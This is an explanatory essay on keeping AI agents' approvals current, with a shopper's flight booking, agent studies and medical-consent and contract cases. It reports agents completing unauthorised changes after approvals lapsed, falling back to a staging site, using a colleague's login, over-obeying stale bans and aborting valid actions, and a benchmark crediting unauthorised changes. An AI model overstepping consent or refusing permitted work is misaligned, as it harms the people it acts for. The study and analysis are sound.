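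Mandates also serve as evidence in disputes, where a missing premise could hurt Ana. If she complains about a plane ticket to a conference held online, her signed mandate shows that she authorised this flight at this price, but not why she wanted it. According to Goodwin, the outcome of a dispute between a user and the agent's provider will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. This should make approvals easier to prove, but it will help Ana only if the information includes her premises.

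### An experiment with standing rules

People can also record their permissions as standing rules for whole kinds of action, such as "never read my private messages". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. The 113 American participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The user's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

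Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

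| | Approving each action | Review by a model | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some participants late and put all of them in the standing-rules group. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group.

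The rules themselves let little overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action.

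The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the assistant never asked people whose rule was "never", and they might have refused. But this can't explain the whole gap, because participants approved 133 of 245 overreach actions (54%) even if every action that a rule settled automatically is counted as a refusal.

Some participants may have chosen "ask" because the categories were broad. Spending, for instance, included both the ride to the airport, which the task required, and the lounge pass, so a "never" rule would have blocked both. But 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for private data, where every action was overreach. They didn't know which actions were coming, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

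It is less clear why participants then said yes so often. They were asked to approve 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data can't confirm this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a feeling of control is a poor sign that an approval system works.

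The participants had no real money at stake, and the study was about overreach, not outdated approvals. It bears on Ana's case because "ask me" postpones a decision without recording anything to guide it. If the assistant asks on Friday, "Buy the flight for $455?", she may well say yes without thinking about the conference. Showing her Monday's purpose and premises beside the question might help, though Yan didn't test that.

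### Narrow approvals and broad ones

Ana could have approved only this flight, today, at exactly $420. The assistant would then have had to ask her again whenever the fare changed, and repeated requests can wear people down until they agree to anything. She could also have approved any flight to the city this month for up to $700, but then the assistant might have bought a ticket without checking with her, even though the conference had moved online.

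Goodwin finds the same trade-off in merchants' terms and conditions. Requiring users to review these terms before each purchase would reduce the risk more but make the product less attractive.

Broad approvals become less reliable over time. Suppose Ana lets an agent renew her train pass every month for a year, and after the fifth payment she takes a job she can walk to. The remaining seven payments would still meet the limits on payee, amount and frequency. AP2's advice to choose the shortest workable expiry doesn't solve this, because the task she gave the agent takes a year.

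It is better to be strict only about what matters to the principal. Ana's price limit can be loose, but the premise that the conference is in person should be strict. For the train pass, the condition "as long as I work at the same office" would be more useful than a lower price cap.

Users won't always know in advance where they want to be strict. Yan suggests that software could learn this from their repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for them to confirm. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could offer to stop asking about that person but still ask about new recipients.

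Even a well-chosen list of premises will miss something, so the record also needs an expiry date. After that date the agent asks the principal again, which gives them a chance to consider anything the list left out. For Ana's flight, a week seems about right. For the train pass, she would probably accept a one-line question every three months.

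## Checking for changes at the moment of acting

A record of Ana's premises helps only if the assistant compares it with the facts just before paying. Suppose it checks on Wednesday, finds that the premises still hold, and then waits until Friday for her employer to confirm her leave. If it pays on Friday without checking again, it is relying on information that is two days old. Security engineers call this a gap between *time of check* and *time of use*.

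*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that doesn't recheck its spending limit could cost a company money. The company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new one. Because the seller is another organisation, the company's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

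Agency law would probably not excuse a human buyer who could have read the new limit at any time, but the company may still have to honour the deal, because the seller couldn't see that limit.

The easiest fix is for the agent to reread the limit before closing the deal. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that the security organisation OWASP describes almost the same case. OWASP advises authorising each action afresh and issuing permissions that cover one task and expire.

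A secure system should check every access when it happens rather than rely on a broad permission issued at the start, a principle much older than AI agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply it to each call that an agent makes to an outside tool and count enforcement at that point among the main unsolved problems. These checks matter most for agents that run for months. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that permissions can outlive the consent that justified them and that most systems cannot detect this.

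### Five conditions for one approval

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out five conditions that have to hold at the instant an action takes effect. For Ana's flight they look like this:

| Condition | What has to be true | Ana's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Live approval | The permission covers this action and is still in force | Ana hasn't withdrawn it, and it hasn't expired |
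| Current premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | The conference is still in person, and the airline still plans to fly |
| Completed prior steps | Whatever had to come first has happened | Her employer has confirmed her leave |
| Exact match | The action about to happen is the one she approved | One seat on the same flight, from the airline itself, for at most $480, with no extras |
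| Permitted route | The agent may still act in this way on this task | Ana hasn't passed the booking to her employer's travel office |

Santos-Grueiro always requires a live approval and an exact match, while premises, prior steps and a permitted route matter only when the action depends on them. Each condition can fail while the others hold. If Ana writes "don't book the flight" on Thursday, the flight, fare and conference haven't changed, so an assistant that checks only those will still buy the ticket.

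A single approval should also meet all the conditions. Santos-Grueiro's example is a support ticket that several people can edit. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the same change and later revokes it. Nobody has revoked approval 3, but it was given for version 7.

Suppose a system checks the conditions one by one. It finds a live approval, number 3, and evidence that the premises are current, since approval 4 was for version 8. Both findings are true, but no live approval covers the change at version 8, because approval 3 is out of date and approval 4 is no longer live.

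Let *J* be an approval and *c* a condition. The sound test, ∃*J* ∀*c*, requires some single approval that meets every condition. The faulty test, ∀*c* ∃*J*, requires only that each condition be met by some approval, possibly a different one each time.

Something similar could happen to Ana. On Monday she approves the flight for an in-person conference. On Wednesday the conference moves online, and she writes, "Book it anyway, I'll visit my sister." On Thursday her sister turns out to be away, and Ana withdraws Wednesday's message. A person would understand that the trip is off. But software that stores the two approvals as separate entries might still book the flight, by combining the permission in Monday's approval, which she never withdrew, with the knowledge of the online conference recorded in Wednesday's.

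The remedy is to label every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to, and to reject any action that relies on evidence from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that any action accepted under this rule has a live approval given for the current version. The proof assumes that the services supplying the evidence are honest, that no two approvals share an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. It is unknown how often real systems mix approvals, since the paper's examples are all constructed.

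The rule also keeps agents from stopping too often. One complete approval is enough, so if two managers have each approved a payment and one changes her mind, the other's approval still covers it.

### The last moment before the act

Circumstances can still change between the final check and the action. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two separate services, one holding approvals and the other holding tickets. Checking both services shortly before acting prevented the action in all 15 runs where the approval had already lapsed, but the action went through in all 15 runs where the approval lapsed just after the check.

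To close this gap, the service that makes the change has to check the approval in the same operation. If another service holds the approval, it can issue a reservation, a single-use permission for exactly this action that expires within seconds. A withdrawal during those seconds may still come too late to stop the action. The added delay is small. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a valid approval added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

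Ana's airline can't do this for her premises, because it has no access to the conference's plans. Her assistant can only keep the time between checking them and paying short. It should fill in the passenger details first, check the premises last and then pay at once. If the organisers' email arrives in the second between the check and the payment, even a careful human agent would have bought the ticket.

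An agent's own actions can also make an approval out of date. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. Similarly, if Ana lets her assistant buy a flight and a hotel from a shared budget of $700, the assistant has to check the remaining budget after paying for the flight.

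### Whether models look for changes

Santos-Grueiro also studied whether AI models notice such changes by themselves. Five models each worked through 18 tasks that involved making a lasting change on a test service. Their instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held. After a model took its first preparatory step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on.

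In some runs, the agent received no signal. In others, a notice of the change came with the result of the preparatory step. In a third group, the agent had a tool for looking up the current status but had to decide to use it. Each task came with two different changes, which makes 36 runs per model for each kind of signal. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change.

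| Model | Silent | Announced | Status tool available | Used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's figures exclude runs that Anthropic's interface blocked. Across the whole study, it blocked 107 of Fable's 288 runs under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless security work. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are a skewed sample and Fable's row isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

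The silent column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent could not have discovered the change from anything it could read, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The other 14 are a fairer test, because the agent's ordinary reading tools would have shown the change. Gemma still made unauthorised changes in 13 of these, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

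The GPT and Claude models almost always obeyed a notice. Qwen often didn't, but in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

The status tool made much less difference, except for GPT. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in only 12 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22. Sonnet had obeyed every notice, so it evidently could follow the rule but didn't check for changes. The tasks were synthetic and each model ran them only once per condition, but the difference between Sonnet's 0 unauthorised completions with notices and 22 with the tool is too large to attribute to chance.

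Santos-Grueiro found the same habit in longer coding tasks, where agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. The release instructions gave a command for checking the approval. They also named a staging site, which had its own approval, to use if the main approval was lost. In 12 runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner withdrew the main approval without notice. None of the agents used the command before trying to publish. After the service refused, the agent published to the staging site in 11 runs and stopped in the other. A fallback with its own approval can therefore keep a task going when the main approval is withdrawn. Ana could add one to her record, such as a refundable ticket for up to $550.

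*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) distinguishes more directly between checking for a change and acting on it. An agent inherited six notes about a business and could check the sources of only two before deciding. One note forbade a discount, but a newer record had lifted the ban. In the main run, six models checked that note in about 20% of episodes, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki made sure the models saw the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions followed it.

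The models were too cautious here and kept to a ban that no longer applied. They checked the note far more often (67%) when Nakayashiki removed the ban from it, apparently because a firmly worded limit looks settled. Showing the date of the latest source beside each note made little difference. Adding one sentence that told the models to give priority to notes stating a limit on an option they were considering helped more, raising the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points in a related set of notes. "Check whether anything has changed" is probably too vague an instruction for Ana's assistant, and "check whether the conference is still in person" should work better.

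*STT-Arena* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, lists acting on outdated information as a dominant failure. Models kept to their old plans and repeated the same calls instead of first checking the current state. A good score on a test that announces its changes is therefore only partly reassuring. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for instance, gives agents explicit notice of what has changed and where to find the current version, and its designers state that it doesn't test whether agents detect unannounced changes.

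Some tests of AI agents don't measure authorisation. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and added a rule that the customer's permission could be withdrawn. When the permission ended just before the agent acted, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the unauthorised change in all 12 runs, and the official scoring gave them all full credit. The agents could hardly have known, so the result doesn't show that they were careless. The scoring is at fault because it checks only whether the database ends up in the right state. A company that uses these scores to choose a shopping agent won't learn whether the agent stops when its permission ends.

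Ana should have the software around the model check for changes, rather than leaving the model to decide whether to look. Before every payment, the software can fetch the conference page and her new messages and show the model any changes. The model is then told about every change the software can find, and the better models handled announced changes well.

Notices can also make a model too cautious to be of much use. In a separate test by Santos-Grueiro, models read the result of a validity check and then had to go ahead or abort, with no chance to look again. GPT went ahead with only 4 of 215 actions that the check had marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones.

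### Which changes deserve a new look

Most changes don't matter, and software that reopened Ana's approval after every one would soon wear her out.

Shajari suggests sorting changes by their effect on authority. Some changes affect the basis of an authorisation, meaning something it depends on, and a subset of these also alter what the agent is generally allowed to do. Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department has cleared a pending order for $8,000. If the department withdraws its clearance, the agent's general limit is still $10,000, but this order can no longer go ahead. A system that checked only the general limit would miss the change.

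Shajari's design therefore keeps two counters. One goes up when the agent's general authority changes, and the other goes up when there is a change in something that particular approvals depend on. Each waiting action carries the counter values from when it was approved, and the system rejects the action if those values no longer match the current ones. Shajari tested the first counter in a simulated trading system but has not built the second, the one that would catch the withdrawn clearance.

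Ana's approval is for a single purchase, so the assistant can ask two simpler questions: does the change affect anything in her record, and if so, would the purchase still pass? A new aircraft affects nothing in the record, so the assistant can ignore it. A fare of $455 does affect the record, but the purchase still passes because Ana's limit is $480. The move online makes a premise in the record false, so the purchase no longer passes.

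Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. An agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective product, under a £100 limit, and waits for approval. Any change to the data in the meantime is a *version conflict*. It is also a *decision conflict* if it undermines the reasons for the refund.

| Change while the refund is waiting | What the system does |
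|---|---|
| The customer changes her display name | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| A correction shows that the product was not defective | Sends the agent back to reconsider |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker has already paid the refund | Blocks the refund |

Lyu and colleagues compared this with cruder policies in 210,000 simulated runs. A system that never checked let through all 126,000 actions that had become invalid. One that restarted after every change let none through, but also discarded all 84,000 that were still valid. The selective system handled every run correctly, but this is limited evidence because the runs repeat only 15 distinct situations and were graded by the same rules the system followed. The experiment shows that selective checking works when someone has written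 the right rules.

Checking again just before acting takes some human attention. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that can approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before it pays, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The authors, some of whom work for a company in this business, ran 42 scripted cases with and without a final check. The check identified all 15 approvals that later events had undermined, and stopped 14 of the actions in time. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, compared with 5 without the check. One of its stops was unnecessary, because an amount had changed but stayed within the same limit.

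Checking for any change, rather than only relevant ones, led to needless reviews. In five further cases, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. A system that treated any change to the file as important re-examined its decisions 74 times, while one that tracked only the relevant facts never re-examined them.

A fact can also change and then change back. Under Bhadane and colleagues' rule, the old approval remains invalid, and the system has to decide again. This is stricter than the earlier view of the jeweller's agent, which could presumably buy silver once the price returned to normal. Either approach can be right. If Ana's fare jumps to $610 and drops back to $420 overnight, she has no reason to care. But if the conference moves online and then back to the venue, she may have made other plans in between, so the assistant should ask.

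A change may also affect only part of an approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, describe a user who books flights for two passengers and then moves the second to another date. The new fare is $120, above the user's $100 limit. Their system keeps the approval for the first passenger and asks only about the limit for the second. It also records separately whether a price is up to date and whether the user has authorised it, since an accurate new quote of $120 still exceeds the limit.

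This reduces the number of questions only if the system knows which parts of an approval depend on each other. Suppose Ana moves her trip to a holiday weekend. Her $480 limit might look unaffected, but she chose it for an ordinary weekday. When one part of an approval changes, it is worth asking whether the person would have set the other parts differently.

### Premises that nobody recorded

All of these methods compare present conditions with a list of things that matter, so none can find a premise missing from the list. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly excludes facts the policy leaves out. Shajari treats detecting unknown changes as an open research problem.

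Lyu and colleagues tested a system that links each pending action to the facts it depends on. They deleted the one link that mattered in a random share of unsafe cases. The system wrongly allowed 0.95% of the unsafe actions with 1% of the links missing, 5.05% with 5% missing, and 9.97% with 10% missing. Nearly every missing link led to a mistake because the system had no second check. As a precaution, a developer can link an action to everything the agent read while preparing it. This makes up for missing links but requires more checking, and it can't supply a premise that nobody thought of.

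The assistant also has to be able to find out about the change. If the organisers announce the move to an online conference only on a social network that the assistant doesn't read, it will miss the change even with a perfect list of premises. When a lookup fails, the assistant should treat the premise as unconfirmed. If the conference website is down on Friday, for example, the assistant shouldn't rely on Monday's answer.

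Ana's record includes a purpose to cover such gaps. Before paying, the software can use that purpose to ask the model whether it has seen anything since Monday that would stop Ana from attending the conference in person. The answer still depends on the model's judgement. The software should supply both Monday's date and today's, since models have a poor sense of how much time has passed.

The assistant can also ask Ana, when she approves the flight, what would make her cancel. That question is easier to answer than a request to list her assumptions. If she later turns down a purchase for a reason that isn't in the record, the assistant can offer to add that reason to the premises for her next trip.

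## Is it still the same action? The scope of medical consent

Suppose the assistant finds on Friday that the flight Ana picked has sold out. The same airline has a seat for $430 on a flight that leaves two hours later. The conference is still in person, the price is under her limit and her leave has come through, but Ana never agreed to this flight. The assistant first has to decide whether buying the seat would still be the action she approved.

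Surgeons often face this question because they may learn what is wrong only after the patient is unconscious. Courts treat it separately from whether the doctor explained the risks. In a 1980 judgment that the law firm Wagners quotes, the Supreme Court of Canada limited *battery* (here, treating someone's body without permission) to cases where the patient did not consent or the treatment went beyond what the patient agreed to, except in emergencies. A doctor who performs the agreed operation but fails to mention a risk commits a different kind of wrong.

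### The other ear

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown of the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a surgeon who changed his plan after his patient was anaesthetised. Mohr had consulted Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, about her right ear. Williams found a polyp and what appeared to be diseased bone, and she agreed to let him remove both. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it in worse condition, with dead bone in the inner wall. The right ear was in better condition than he had expected, so he operated on the left one instead.

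Mohr said the operation had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to throw out her claim. Brown wrote that a patient who weighs the dangers of an operation and agrees to it authorises the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Williams had operated skilfully and meant no harm, which could reduce the damages but didn't change the fact that he lacked her permission.

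Williams also argued that Mohr's family doctor had consented for her. The doctor was in the room, looked at the left ear, confirmed the diagnosis and raised no objection. But he was there to calm a nervous patient, and nothing showed that he had authority to accept a change of plan. Some agents have a second AI model review their actions. If that model doesn't object to the later flight, its silence likewise isn't Ana's consent, unless she has authorized it to decide for her.

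### When a surgeon may go further

Brown accepted that a surgeon must sometimes go beyond the plan. Together with the general American rule quoted in *Chambers v. Nottebaum* (1957), his opinion gives four conditions for extending an operation:

- the surgeon makes the discovery during an operation that the patient agreed to;
- nobody anticipated the condition;
- leaving it alone would endanger the patient's life or health;
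- it is impracticable to get consent first.

Williams had trouble meeting the first and third. He found the disease in a separate examination of an ear he had no permission to operate on, and Mohr had never noticed anything wrong with that ear. A jury had to decide whether it needed immediate surgery.

Three later cases show the limits of the rule. The two Canadian cases are *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), summarised in *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, and *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), described by Case Judgments. The third is *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), in which Chief Justice Barnhill wrote for the Supreme Court of North Carolina.

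| Case | Patient agreed to | Surgeon found | Surgeon did | Danger in waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohr | Surgery on the right ear | Worse disease in the left ear | Operated on the left ear | Not established | Claim could go to a jury |
| Marshall | Hernia repair | A diseased testicle | Removed it | To his health and possibly his life | Claim dismissed |
| Murray | Caesarean section | Fibroids in the womb | Tied her tubes | None immediate | $3,000 in damages |
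| Kennedy | Removal of the appendix | Enlarged cysts on an ovary | Punctured them | None immediate, but the cysts might grow | Claim dismissed |

Marshall's and Murray's cases fit the conditions, but Kennedy's doesn't, because her cysts were less than an inch across and treating them could have waited. Barnhill dealt with this by reading her consent more broadly. He held that when a patient agrees to a major internal operation, the consent is general unless there is proof to the contrary, and the surgeon may treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if good surgery requires it. This applies only when the patient can't consent at the time and nobody who can consent for her is immediately available.

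Barnhill's reason was anaesthesia. The older, stricter rule dates from a time when patients were awake during surgery, usually at home, and the surgeon could ask them for permission. By 1956 they were unconscious before the surgeon could complete the diagnosis. Barnhill asked whether Parrott should have taken off his gown and searched the hospital for a relative, or closed the incision and told Kennedy later that she might need another operation. Expert witnesses testified that they would also have punctured the cysts.

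That argument is persuasive for a cyst, which hardly anyone would want to keep. It would be alarming if it also covered Murray's case. Her fibroids were in the area of the incision, and her surgeon could have said that he was using his professional judgement. But tying her tubes prevented a future pregnancy rather than treating the fibroids, and whether to risk a pregnancy was her decision. The court held that the general consent form her husband had signed didn't authorise the sterilisation either.

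### Necessity and convenience

Under the UK government's *Reference guide to consent* (2009), which applies to England, a surgeon may be justified in adding a procedure if waiting until the patient wakes would be unreasonable, for example because the patient's life is in danger. The surgeon may not add it "merely because it is convenient". The guide's example is a hysterectomy, which surgeons should never perform without explicit consent unless it is necessary to save life.

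Doing more than the patient agreed to may be very convenient, even for the patient. If Murray had wanted to be sterilised, doing everything at once would have spared her a second operation, anaesthetic and recovery. That still didn't justify sterilising her without asking her, because she could have woken up, heard about the fibroids and decided before any further pregnancy.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if the surgeon had stopped and asked the patient later. Marshall might have come to serious harm. Murray would have kept the chance to make an irreversible choice herself. Kennedy would have faced a second operation for a cyst that might or might not have grown, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was reason enough not to wait.

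"Necessary" can also mean either needed to complete the operation or needed to prevent harm. According to the summary of *Marshall*, the surgeon had to remove the testicle to treat the hernia, and he was also protecting the patient's health. The extension rule is based on preventing harm. If an approved operation can't succeed without some major extra step, and the patient is in no danger, the surgeon can stop and explain the problem when the patient wakes.

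The English guide and Barnhill also justify extra procedures differently. For Barnhill, the patient's consent covers them, while the guide treats them as outside the original consent and justifies them by the patient's best interests. The guide's approach is safer for software because an emergency step recorded as an exception leaves the agent no approval to reuse. If the agent records the step as "approved", it may take the same step next month when there is no emergency.

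### Agreeing in advance on the unexpected

Many surprises are of a foreseeable kind. A surgeon who opens an abdomen doesn't know what else is in there, but has a fair idea of what might be. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in the GMC's *Decision making and consent* (2020) that they must not exceed the scope of a patient's consent except in an emergency. It considers agreeing the scope beforehand particularly important in four situations:

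- treatment will come in stages, with chances to adjust it in between;
- different professionals will provide different parts;
- there may be an opportunity for another procedure while the patient is in no state to decide;
- a specific harm is a significant risk, and there would be more than one way to deal with it.

All four have counterparts in an agent's work. A long task has stages, one agent may hand part of it to another, new options can appear while the user is away, and a failed booking may have several possible fixes. Doctors should also discuss with patients which options they might prefer later and what would influence that choice. Ana's assistant could do the same on Monday by asking, "If this flight sells out, would you take a later one?"

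Consent forms differ in how much they permit. On NHS Wales' *Consent Form 1* (2024), the doctor lists any extra procedures that may become necessary, such as a blood transfusion. The patient accepts others only if they are needed to save life or prevent serious harm to health, and can list procedures that she doesn't want carried out without further discussion. The draft *Total Laparoscopic Hysterectomy Consent Form* (2022) from the BSGE, a British society of gynaecological surgeons, has a similar space for listing unwanted procedures. Patients who sign the *Request for Treatment Consent Form* (2020) from CCDHB, a New Zealand health board, agree that staff might carry out additional procedures "deemed to be essential" after an unexpected finding. A hypothetical American form in an article hosted by MDedge is much broader and covers any additional procedures the surgeon judges appropriate.

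The American wording is the surgical version of telling an agent to do whatever else is needed. It saves the surgeon from asking, but the patient can't tell what she has agreed to. *Informed Consent*, an analysis in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, warns that a general consent alone doesn't protect a doctor from a battery claim. The Welsh form is a better model for an agent's record, because it separates the extras that the person accepts from those that need another conversation. Ana's record could have two more lines:

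- **May also do:** book the airline's next flight that day, if it lands before 6 pm and costs no more than $480.
- **Not without asking:** use another seller, another card or another date.

The assistant could buy the $430 seat at once with the first line in place, provided the flight lands in time. Without that line, it has to ask, because her record already includes an instruction to hold off if anything else goes wrong.

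Even when a patient has agreed to treatment in advance, the GMC expects doctors to talk to her again just before it starts, in case the options or her wishes have changed. It counts a change to any aspect of the treatment as a particular reason to review her decision. Judges have used a similar safeguard in a case that reached the House of Lords (1989), then Britain's highest court, where doctors wanted to sterilise a woman who lacked the capacity to consent. The court order allowed any party to return to court if there was a "material change" in circumstances before the operation.

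### Substitutes, sellers, files and extra steps

A shop that has run out of one brand of oat milk may offer another brand or almond milk. Most people would accept either, but for someone with a nut allergy, almond milk is a different purchase. Whether a substitute counts as the same product depends on the features the person chose the original for.

Alexi's *Kanis v. Sinclair* describes a surgical substitution of this kind. A patient agreed that the surgeon would sterilise her by clipping her fallopian tubes, which she believed would be easier to reverse if she later wanted a child. The consent form mentioned only sterilisation, and the surgeon cauterised the tubes instead. Both methods produce the result named on the form, but the patient had chosen clipping for a reason that the form left out. An agent that has only the description "flight to the conference" is also missing the reason for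 the user's choice. If Ana picked the earlier flight because she is giving a talk that afternoon, the later one is useless to her, even though it goes to the same city on the same day.

A different seller can matter even when the product is identical. A patient who signs the Welsh form accepts that the hospital can't guarantee a particular surgeon, only one with appropriate experience. Most shoppers probably feel the same way about sellers. If a user orders a common phone charger and names no shop, the agent can reasonably switch from one established retailer to another on the same terms. It can't switch to an unknown seller, because the buyer relies on the seller to deliver the goods and refund her if they are faulty. In Ana's case, the agent can't switch sellers at all, because her record requires payment to the airline itself.

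*Mohr* applies most directly to files. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a missing receipt in her tax folder. It isn't there, so the agent searches her medical folder and her private messages. The agent may have technical access to all three, but that doesn't give it permission to search them, just as being able to reach both of Mohr's ears didn't give Williams permission to operate on both. Looking can be an intrusion even if the agent changes nothing. If the agent comes across a corrupted file while working in the tax folder, it should report it, because it found the problem during the approved task, but it has no permission to search the rest of the disk for others.

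Extra steps are harder, because few tasks go exactly to plan. The airline's payment page may ask for Ana's passport number or require an account. Agency law allows more here than medical consent does, since it covers incidental steps such as buying the courier's petrol. Typing a passport number Ana has already given the assistant for travel bookings is clearly incidental. Opening a free account probably is too. Taking out a credit card to get past a declined payment isn't, although the purchase can't go through without it.

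So an agent can't show that the user consented to a step just by showing that the task needed it. The coding agents that Lim and Neo tested had no working login of their own, and in that sense they needed their colleague's. A better test is whether the user would be surprised to learn of the step afterwards. If she would be, the step is a separate decision for her to make.

### How far the comparison holds

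The most obvious difference is that Ana is awake and has a phone. Barnhill's broad reading of consent depends on the patient being unable to answer and on the harm of a second operation, and neither applies to her. He could also point to an accepted surgical practice, which experts described under oath. Nobody has established a comparable standard for what a careful shopping agent does when a flight sells out. Without these justifications, an agent has little reason to treat an ordinary approval as permission to fix any related problem it finds.

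Some software tasks, like some operations, are unsafe to stop partway through. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new system and discovers that some won't transfer, stopping there may leave both systems unusable. The agent may then have grounds to do what is needed to leave things safe, such as restoring the old system, but not to redesign the new one. Similarly, under the GMC's emergency guidance, doctors should choose the option that least restricts the patient's rights and future choices, and tell her what they did and why once she has recovered enough to understand.

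The other difference works in the agent's favour. The law protects a person's body so strictly that Mohr could sue even over an operation the court thought generally beneficial. A shopping budget doesn't need that much protection. If an agent buys a different brand of kitchen roll for the same price, the user may be mildly annoyed, but she can return it. She may be happy to let the agent make small substitutions for her convenience, but she should decide that, and the convenience of the agent or its developer doesn't give the agent permission.

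Several conclusions hold despite both differences. An action can turn out well and still be unauthorised, so Ana's delight with the later flight wouldn't show that the assistant was entitled to buy it. Being partway through one job doesn't give permission to start another. If a surgeon may not add a procedure merely to spare a patient a second operation, an agent can hardly justify an unapproved purchase on the grounds that it saved Ana from reading a message. Agreeing on likely extras beforehand is, if anything, easier for a shopper than for a patient, who may be frightened or in pain.

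Much of what people entrust to agents also deserves more protection than a grocery order. If an agent forwards a private message to a stranger by mistake, or deletes photographs that have no backup, a refund can't undo the harm. For actions like these, the agent should follow Brown's rule and stay within the consent it has, even when the extra step is small and the user would probably have agreed.

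## Has the purpose failed? Frustration and material change in contract law

Sometimes the action is exactly the one the person approved, but the reason for it no longer exists. If the organisers move Ana's conference online, the $420 ticket still matches what she approved, but she no longer needs to travel to attend.

Judges have dealt with the same problem in contracts since the nineteenth century, and their cases show what it means for a purpose to fail. An agent can use much of their reasoning, but their standard is very strict, for a reason that mostly doesn't apply until the agent has paid.

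### An old idea about promises

The idea that promises assume unchanged circumstances is much older than the cases. In *On Duties*, Cicero imagines a man who leaves a sword with a friend and asks for it back after losing his mind. Cicero thinks the friend should keep it. About a century later, Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that no one can accuse him of breaking his word unless everything is the same as when he promised. Taken literally, that would excuse almost any broken promise, but Seneca's own examples are more moderate. He would go to a dinner he had promised to attend if it was cold, but not if it was snowing.

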